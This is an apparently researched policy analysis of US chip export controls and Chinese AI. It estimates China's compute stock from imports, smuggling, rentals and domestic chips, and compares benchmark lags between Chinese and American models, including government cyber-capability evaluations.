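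Woodward and Rogoyski worry mainly about cyber defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that over 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. If attackers have such models, defenders will want them too, and an ally that loses access in a crisis would lose part of its defence. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords still account for most successful intrusions.

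They recommend six measures to dependent states:

1. Negotiate guarantees of access with the producing state.
2. Run models on computers at home, even if others trained them.
3. Keep open-weight models as a fallback.
4. Pool computing and expertise with neighbours.
5. Train and keep skilled people.
6. Maintain ordinary computer security, which helps whatever happens to AI.

The list leaves out training a leading model because the cost grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year, which rules it out for nearly every country. Running one is far cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100s, so 1,700 H100s could hold 94 copies. A medium-sized country could afford that many chips for its hospitals, ministries and network defenders. Washington could refuse to sell that country the next generation, but it could not remotely withdraw the weights, and ordinary chips already in the country would keep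 working.

Falling back on open-weight models has its own political risk, since the best ones now come mostly from Chinese companies. Woodward and Rogoyski find this option both more capable and more exposed than people commonly assume. An ally that relied on Moonshot's or Alibaba's models might face American pressure to drop them, and would have to check for itself that they were safe to use in sensitive systems. Pooling would protect Europe much better against losing access to a model than against losing its supply of new chips, because its gigafactories would mostly run on American designs.

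Guarantees would be the most valuable of the six, and the Netherlands is better placed than most to ask for one. Washington wants tighter limits on ASML, which the Netherlands could offer in exchange for assured access to chips and models. The MATCH Act would weaken that position by letting Washington impose the limits without Dutch agreement.

Countries that are not US allies have more freedom to hedge between the United States and China. Malaysia, which now needs licences for most of its chips, is building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology, Techkoll reported in December 2026.

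## Counting chips: production, smuggling and stocks

To find out whether the controls have left China short of compute, analysts estimate how many chips Chinese companies own or rent. They use company accounts, court cases, customs records and factory capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all the sources and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 14% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

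A chip's rating in H100-equivalents is usually its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. The rating doesn't account for memory or software.

| Source of China's compute, end of 2025 | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
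| Chinese designs | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

More than half of the total is smuggled or rented, the parts outsiders can see least well. A companion article from ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing Chinese developers need to train and serve their models, and also reached 2.8 million. Its author warns that both counts could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

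A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to an official Chinese speech that gives the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the table's figure of 1.8 million for China. If they counted 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000.

### Legal imports

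Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in the year or so before BIS restricted that chip, and then nearly 1.5 million H20s.

Those H20s add only 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the unit measures arithmetic speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, they match about 1.8 million H100s. China's shortage of chips for serving models was therefore much smaller than the table suggests.

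Legal sales added little to China's supply in 2026, since Nvidia probably delivered no more than 100,000 of the chips that BIS had approved. The 780,000 or so approved chips that were not delivered would have given China nearly as much compute as all the AI chips Huawei is making this year. Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, so part of the shortage is the result of its own policy.

### Smuggled chips: estimates from known cases

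The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 together and makes the estimate in two ways:

1. It lists every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The result is 530,000.
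2. It multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each one sells in a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The result is 700,000.

Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is higher than ChinaTalk's count of 452,000, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

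Two cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the compute in the list of allegations. The detection rate is also largely a guess. Epoch's researchers based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and let it vary from 10% to 80%. If investigators find big schemes more easily than small ones, scaling up from two big schemes will exaggerate the total.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both later ones borrow from CNAS. The estimates also change a lot with each new case. For example, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke.

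Analysts who count only what they can document find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or about 450 chips at $30,000 each. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. These are minimums, since most records aren't public.

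### Smuggled chips: estimates from trade data

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In December 2026 its analysts, Nanos and colleagues, wrote that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. They put the value visible in public trade statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026 alone.

Their main public evidence is a mismatch in customs records. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped. A server made in Taiwan and sent on from Malaysia therefore appears as a Taiwanese import in China's statistics and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

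That shows servers reach China indirectly, but not that anyone broke the law. The ratio of 75 is so high partly because Taiwan ships so little directly to China. Licensed H200s would add to the mismatch, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they travel through the United States.

The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which China can import freely. Nanos and colleagues use price to tell these from AI servers. The servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers rarely cost close to that much, so many of these machines probably contained AI chips. But an average can't show how many did, or which chips they contained. The firm also believes that reexports from the United States are the largest single source, but it reserves further details for paying subscribers.

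Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses a narrower comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Compared with this gap of about $3 billion over two years, $11 billion in a single year looks like a steep rise, although the larger figure seems to cover more countries.

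### How many chips is 1.5 gigawatts?

The answer depends on the kind of chip and on what the power figure includes. Suppose it covers whole data centres, with about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 kilowatts for each B200, counting the rest of the server and the cooling. Then

1.5 GW ÷ 1.5 kW = 1 million H100s

1.5 GW ÷ 2 kW = 750,000 B200s, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents

If each type drew half of the power, the total would be about 875,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If SemiAnalysis counted only the power drawn by the chips themselves, all these numbers would roughly double. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide need a little over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would support up to 2.2 million, somewhat more than the even split gives.

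At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwell chips, the $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips, equivalent to 550,000 H100s. Adding these to Epoch's median for the two previous years gives about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the 1.5 gigawatts is plausible if it covers whole data centres. A total of around a million H100-equivalents by late 2026 seems a reasonable central guess, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

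### Prosecutions and Nvidia's account

American prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, though other passages imply that most of the servers did. A plea deal in a much smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the other allegations.

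The evidence about Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of November's dispute in Washington, is less direct. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own checks of its data centres found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in storage or somewhere else, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China. The Commerce Department needs less proof to put a company on the Entity List than a court needs to convict it. According to Rhodium Group, the department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026.

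Nvidia's account has changed. In May 2025 Huang denied that diversion was happening. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion", and adds that China had a healthy black market in Nvidia chips. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

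In his written statement, Huang says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he did not think Megaspeed was doing so. He does not estimate in it how many chips smugglers have moved. Nvidia may be able to provide better numbers, as it has introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The committee's chairman also said he would require the company to preserve all its records on the matter, according to Hendrix's transcript.

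### Rented chips

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk adds up known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The US government did not know the total either. In August 2026, BIS was only beginning to map what Chinese companies rented abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

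Public evidence leaves wide uncertainty about how much American computing power Chinese companies rent. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud companies hold, allows for what American developers rent, and concludes that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is the most they could rent, and the true number is probably much closer to the lower one.

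The delay in sending data to and from China doesn't seem to stop Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests that it makes most of the compute unusable for that purpose. The chips in a training cluster have to exchange data quickly with each other, but the engineers can be anywhere, and INF Tech trained its models in Indonesia. China's limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

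ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents for the year and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A few weeks later, Washington restricted such rentals. If BIS enforces the new rule, the total should fall in 2027.

### Chinese chips

By the end of 2025 Chinese designers had supplied chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. Huawei's Ascends made up more than three-quarters of that total. Alibaba's chip division had sold about 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that they are equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon had each shipped between 160,000 and 200,000 chips, together equivalent to fewer than 100,000 H100s.

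Many of the Ascend chips were designed in China but built from foreign parts. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million pieces of Ascend silicon made by TSMC, according to The Decoder, and each Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, uses two. The 910C's memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix.

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 430,000 of them are 910Cs, each worth nearly 0.8 of an H100. The other 1.07 million belong to the new 950 series and are worth about half an H100 each, so

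430,000 × 0.8 + 1,070,000 × 0.5 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million. Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance (TPP), is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. At 16-bit precision, it would be about 6% if all of Nvidia's chips were B300s.

Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR, the first version of the new chip, more highly, placing it between the H100 and the H200, but it seems to compare Huawei's 4-bit speed with Nvidia's 8-bit speed. It also reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. That is only $8,000 a chip if Huawei ships 1.5 million. Epoch's researchers assume $20,000 for the better version of the 950, so either Huawei sells most of its chips cheaply or 1.5 million is too high.

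Ascend chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Ascends need more electricity too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of Huawei's data centres in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, about three times the world average for the same compute. China has plenty of power, so this matters less there than elsewhere.

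### Why memory is the bottleneck

For several years SMIC's factories limited how many Ascends Huawei could make, but they probably no longer do. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is the disc from which a foundry cuts its chips.) Making Ascends would take at most 20,000 wafers a month.

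SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of each piece of silicon in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose D is 0.2. Then 26% of the 910C's pieces, at 6.65 square centimetres, would work, compared with 45% of the 950's, at about 4. This is probably why Huawei made them smaller. A wafer would yield about 64 good pieces of the smaller size, enough for 32 chips, and a year's supply of the 950 series would take less than 3,000 wafers a month. Even if D were 0.5, it would take only about 9,000.

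High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It traces the memory for this year's Ascends as follows:

| Memory | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
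| New Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use new Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, which gives the 950PR a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C and less than half that of an H20. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for reading a user's question, a step that needs a lot of arithmetic but little bandwidth. This is the clearest sign in the production figures that an American control is working, since Huawei has had to design a chip around the lack of faster memory.

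The HBM shortage should ease. CXMT, the leading Chinese producer, had capacity for 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and may have capacity for 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are also improving quickly. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

That 1% is better read as a lower bound than as a forecast. The same restriction applied to 2026 would give Huawei only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of its expected output. An optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would allow 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia's expected output this year.

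### The American and Chinese shares

Customs records offer a check on these counts, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines such records with Chinese production figures and finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. ChinaTalk's count puts China's share at 9%, excluding rented chips, which are in other countries.

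The American share is growing. It reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower than average.

China's stock is growing fast, but more slowly than the world's. Adding the 2026 figures above to ChinaTalk's total gives China about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, assuming that smaller Chinese designers supply another 200,000 and that rentals stay level. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach 66 million by then, and China's share would fall from 14% to about 7%. These numbers are rough, but China would need more than 9 million to keep its share.

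The difference is partly due to the controls, but American companies also have far more to spend. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Prices are better evidence that the controls cause a shortage. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would not pay that if they could get enough chips legally.

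China also looks further behind when countries are compared than when developers are. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well above China's total. But American companies use most of their chips for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so China's 2.8 million would be enough to supply a competitive developer if Beijing concentrated them.

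The United States has roughly five to eight times as much compute in total as China, depending on whether one counts rented chips. In the simple model of the lag, a gap of that size would put Chinese models about eight to ten months behind.

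## Testing models: how far Chinese AI trails

Chip counts suggest that Chinese models should be about eight to ten months behind American ones. Most tests that give both countries' models the same problems put the lag at four to eight months, but the figure depends heavily on which problems the testers choose and how they convert scores into months.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal.

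The gap, measured daily from 2023 to the end of 2025, averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14 months. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By the end of the data, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the tests. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the gap would be six months.

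A third method gives a longer gap still. The open models were on average eight points behind, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so

8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.57 years

or about seven months. The same test results therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months. Epoch's researchers think even these may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American developers don't always release their best models.

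### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing centre for AI models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas. Two of the benchmarks are not public: PortBench, which CAISI wrote, and part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

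CAISI's scoring method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each problem as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten.

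| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
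| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Overall ability, in points | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

*The hacking score for DeepSeek V4 is an estimate from a sample of the puzzles.*

V4 is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given problem. On a problem that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the first three tests. The models score nearly the same on mathematics and science questions, partly because those tests have become too easy to separate them.

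On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its own tests before seeing any results. Critics object to the private tests, and a popular thread on the forum Hacker News called the evaluation a "hit piece", according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The critics have a point, because outsiders can't check a private test and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. The private tests also make up about 30% of the total weight across the nine benchmarks, since CAISI weights the five areas equally and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test in its area.

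But developers can't train their models on private problems, and the gap was also wide on the hacking puzzles, which are public. CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where it compared costs, which an evaluation written to discredit V4 would probably have played down.

### Why a gap of 2.7% says little

Stanford University's AI Index reported a much smaller gap in April 2026. It put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, based on their scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena. Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question.

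Arena's scores work like chess ratings, and only the difference between two scores has a meaning. A lead of 39 points implies that users prefer the American model with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So users would choose the American answer about 56% of the time and the Chinese answer 44%. The percentage gap between the scores depends on the scale's starting point, which is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the gap would be 8.4%, and if it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%, though users' preferences would be the same in both cases.

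A near-even vote is still evidence that ordinary users notice little difference between the models. They mostly ask questions that both models answer well, while CAISI's tests include many problems that one of the models can't solve.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap between Chinese and US AI at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. The fall suggests that Chinese models were improving quickly on whichever tests these figures use. The figures do not show how long China would need to close the last 3%, which could consist of the hardest problems.

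### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best general model until June, on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. When K3 was announced, GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old and Fable 5 about five weeks old.

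K3 also did well in some independent rankings, coming first in Arena's test of building web pages and third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The next day the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more cautious and thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

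Moonshot's choice of benchmarks favoured its model, K3. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 test vision or agents, and none tests hacking, very long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The measured lag also depends on the index. scaling01 finds that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that this preliminary score falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That would make K3 the improvement expected by July rather than a sudden leap.

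A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published the clearest evidence that a gap remained. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests:

- **Attacking a company network.** The testers built a simulated network with about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven in ten for the strongest models.
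- **Exploiting software flaws.** Each model received 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 and the best American models on 20 on average.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows what a model could do against a well-guarded company. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. The results cover only hacking, and K3 did much worse at it than on general tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a rival trained on their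 models' answers would have few good examples to copy.

### The newest measurements

The weakness in hacking did not last long. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released within about two months, scored 54.4% on the same set of browser flaws in the company's own tests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 21.4% for that earlier model and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected defenders of computer systems. The comparison is approximate because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

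Anthropic also tested the new model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can. Anthropic has an interest in publicising the danger of a rival's open model, but the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model it had tested. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models.

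The next table pairs each Chinese model with an older American model of similar ability.

| Chinese model | Released | Similar American model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI, five areas |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI, overall |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | CAISI, hacking only |
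| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5 months | scaling01, using Epoch's method |
| GLM-5.3 | About September 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5 months | Browser flaws; Z.ai's own result |

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the lag in hacking ability also shrank. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the institute measured a lag of four to seven months for the open models of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks than on short, separate tasks.

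In the autumn the gap appeared to widen again. By 8 December American models held all top ten places on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with a score of 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the gap had been four points in January.

Part of that increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55% to complex tasks for agents. Both changes count against models that do best on familiar public tests, so the January and December gaps aren't comparable. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

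A wider gap in points doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. If American models were gaining seven points a month, 18 points would be less than three months of progress. That pace followed several big releases and probably won't continue, so the true lag is likely longer. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months in late November.

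Chinese models have also lost some of their price advantage. On Artificial Analysis' tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A chip shortage could contribute to the higher cost, but so could using many more tokens per answer.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

People who think the controls failed cite two DeepSeek models most often. V3, released in December 2024, was a strong general model, and R1, released in January 2025, was a version of it trained to reason. R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and scores slightly higher on Epoch's index (139 against 137). DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, at a reported cost that seemed tiny. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

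The cost that made headlines was for V3's final training run. DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.6 million

DeepSeek said that this left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million, and the 50,000 Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly had would have cost $1.5 billion. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3 itself.

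In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that V3 fitted the normal fall in costs. Writing in late January 2025, he said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than Sonnet, so a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his figure for Sonnet.

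Epoch's data support the factor of eight but not the whole argument. Epoch estimates that Sonnet's training took 2.7 × 10^25 operations, 8.2 times V3's 3.3 × 10^24, though it labels the Sonnet figure speculative. But V3 scores about 133 on Epoch's index and the first version of Sonnet 130, so V3 doesn't look worse. If the two models were about equally good, DeepSeek was two to three times as efficient as Amodei's trend would predict, which is a real achievement but far smaller than the headlines implied.

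The two models are better evidence about the link-speed limit of October 2022 than about later rules. DeepSeek's engineers got round much of that limit by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication. BIS had replaced the limit more than a year before V3 appeared. DeepSeek's success with chips it could buy legally shows that the first rule left a large gap, but it can't show whether a stricter rule would have stopped the company.

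R1 was also further behind the frontier than its best scores suggested. In tests published by CAISI (2025), it correctly answered 87.5% of the questions on a broad knowledge test, nearly as many as GPT-5, which was about seven months newer. But R1 fixed only 25% of real software faults, while GPT-5 fixed 63%. DeepSeek's lag had grown to about eight months by the time it released V4 in April 2026. This fits Amodei's prediction that developers with large budgets would regain their advantage once reasoning models were no longer new, although other Chinese developers came closer to the frontier again within months.

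### Which chips trained the leading Chinese models

Chinese developers often said which chips they used while those chips were legal. DeepSeek named the H800 for V3 and R1, and acknowledged using some older A100s for early experiments. Moonshot said it had trained Kimi K2, its main model of July 2025, on H800s.

Less is known about more recent models, since a developer that used smuggled chips would have good reason not to mention them. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The official did not say how the government got this information.

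Chinese chips have played a smaller part in training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware, but an image generator is easier to train than a leading language model.

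The final training runs of 2025 needed few chips. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 2,048 H800s could do that in about 60 days. A run of this size would have occupied less than 2% of the H800s that Chinese customers bought before October 2023, so even stopping all sales after that could not have prevented it.

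Epoch's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, about 16 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. In the simple model of the lag, a 16-fold difference would put Kimi K2 Thinking about 13 months behind, but by Epoch's method it was only about seven months behind when it came out. Either Moonshot got far more out of each operation, partly by learning from other developers' models and papers, or the estimate for GPT-5 is too high.

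### What the gap cannot show

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China with a similar country that had free access to chips, and no such country exists. Epoch's data also don't allow a comparison of China before and after the controls, because its index starts in January 2023 and Washington imposed the first limits in October 2022. The longest gap, behind GPT-4, provides little evidence about the controls' effect because OpenAI had finished training that model before the controls began.

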